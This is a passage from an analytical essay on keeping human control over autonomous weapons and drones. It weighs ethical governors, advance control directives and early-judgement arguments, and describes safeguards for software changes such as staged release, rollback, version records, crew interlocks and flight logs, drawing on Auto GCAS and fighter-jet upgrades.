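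The governor resembles run-time assurance, but no sensor can measure the limit it enforces. A rule against striking buses protects a bus only if the software recognises it as a bus. Arkin's group demonstrated the design in simulations, and no armed force has publicly reported using it in combat. Auto GCAS's record therefore provides little evidence of how well the governor would work.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a different method, the advance control directive. It is modelled on the instructions patients sign for a time when they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers and technical experts. The simulations would slow down very fast systems, such as cyber defences, and speed up very slow ones, such as underwater patrols, so that people could follow the decisions. The commander would then sign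 a directive that governs the system while it is out of contact.

The directive would describe the system and the conditions it was built for, list the authorised missions, and record the commander's aims and tolerance of risk. It would also state who is responsible for what, and require the system to keep records for review. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search for trapped miners and a torpedo sent to disable a ship. A commander given misleading or incomplete information could not bear full responsibility, just as a misinformed patient has not really consented.

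President Eisenhower's nuclear pre-delegation, discussed in a chapter by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons without settling exactly when and how they would use them. Devitt's directive would also authorise force in advance, but it would be far more specific and would instruct a machine rather than rely on an officer's discretion.

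The main objection is that circumstances change after the order. Devitt cites medical evidence of this problem, including many studies that found no link between advance directives and the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and even long conversations do not cover every combination of illness and treatment. War is at least as unpredictable. Suppose a commander signs a directive at dawn for attacks on trucks along a supply road, and by mid-morning refugees are using the same road in trucks. The directive protects the refugees only if someone foresaw this and the drone's sensors can distinguish their trucks from the intended targets.

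Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine cannot reconsider the agreement. The first point is persuasive for a narrow task in a place with few civilians. But the machine's inability to reconsider is also the danger, since a soldier who saw the refugees could disobey or ask for new orders. Short expiry times would help, as would voiding the signature after a software update. The directive is still a proposal, and Devitt reports no trial of it.

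Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, defends early judgement more forcefully. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat may be in a white van. He argues that if clues such as the van's movements are reliable enough to guide a person, designers can put them into a model. If the situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a tired operator under pressure is unlikely to do better. He concludes that commanders should decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against civilian deaths, and that operators should watch for patterns that suggest the system is failing instead of second-guessing each attack.

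This argument is good when the operator has no more information than the machine, but weaker when the operator has learned something new, for example from a radio call that the van is an ambulance. A design mistake also affects more attacks than one operator's mistake, because every aircraft repeats it. Watching for patterns would reveal such a mistake only after several strikes. Santoro's essay does not test either arrangement, so it supports better design but does not show that a force can safely drop the last check.

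### Safeguards for the change itself

In addition to meeting any legal duty to retest, a force can make changes to a system safer by releasing them in stages, with a few aircraft getting the new version first. Air forces already install major upgrades this way. Asia Times reported that after test flights in 2018 and the first installations in 2019, 92% of the US Air Force's F-35As had software capable of running Auto GCAS by the following July. Taiwan planned to begin updating its F-16Vs' software in July 2026 and their hardware in September, and to finish by 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). The US Navy is only now starting to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

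Staged release finds common faults quickly but often misses rare ones. If the first few drones carry out 50 attacks, a fault that appears in one attack in 10 will almost certainly show up, but one that appears in one attack in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of showing up.

The delay can also lead to deaths if the new version fixes a deadly problem. Taiwanese lawmakers urged the air force to install Auto GCAS faster after an F-16V disappeared in January 2026, although the air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash. While both versions are in use, an operator may have aircraft on one screen that respond differently to a lost link. The drone unit could avoid this by updating all of an operator's aircraft at the same time.

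Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one causes problems. It is common in civilian software, and forces could prepare for it by keeping a tested copy and practising the switch. But rollback restores only the software. Operators who have adjusted to the new version must change their habits again, and the enemy may have found a weakness in the old one. For the drone unit, going back to "return home" after a lost link would end the unsupervised strikes but bring back the jamming problem. Switching mid-flight would be even riskier, so the unit should normally wait until the aircraft has landed.

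Version records show what each aircraft is running. Without them, anyone rolling back a change has to guess which version to restore. The records need to include the veto period, loss-of-link behaviour, operating area and number of aircraft per operator, because a commander can change all of these without installing new software.

Crews need retraining before a change takes effect. This could be enforced with an interlock, a device or rule that blocks an action until a set condition is met. For example, the drone unit's new mode could stay locked until every operator on the shift had practised with it. An interlock would also have suited the Patriot launcher restriction, which commanders improvised in wartime. Operators should practise situations in which their old habit gives the wrong result, not just be briefed on the new rule. However, a strict interlock could deny the unit an urgent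 fix because one operator was ill. If commanders can bypass it, they may do so whenever training is inconvenient.

Logs can show which settings were in force when something went wrong. Auto GCAS is required to record every automatic recovery so that engineers can look for false alarms and missed dangers. A drone's log should record the active mode, the state of the link, the software version, the time of each command, who changed a setting and whether the crew was notified.

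A log prevents nothing by itself, and investigators have to be able to recover it. Taiwan's air force took about two months to retrieve the flight recorder of its lost F-16V from the sea, and the manufacturer was still decoding the data in late May. Drones that explode on their targets destroy their recorders too, so the data survives only if it is transmitted first. Transmission can reveal an aircraft's position and fails under jamming, while the enemy could learn exactly how the unit's controls work from a log that survives in a captured drone. The operator's station can safely keep its own record of every setting and command, but after the link drops, that record can show only what the aircraft was supposed to do.
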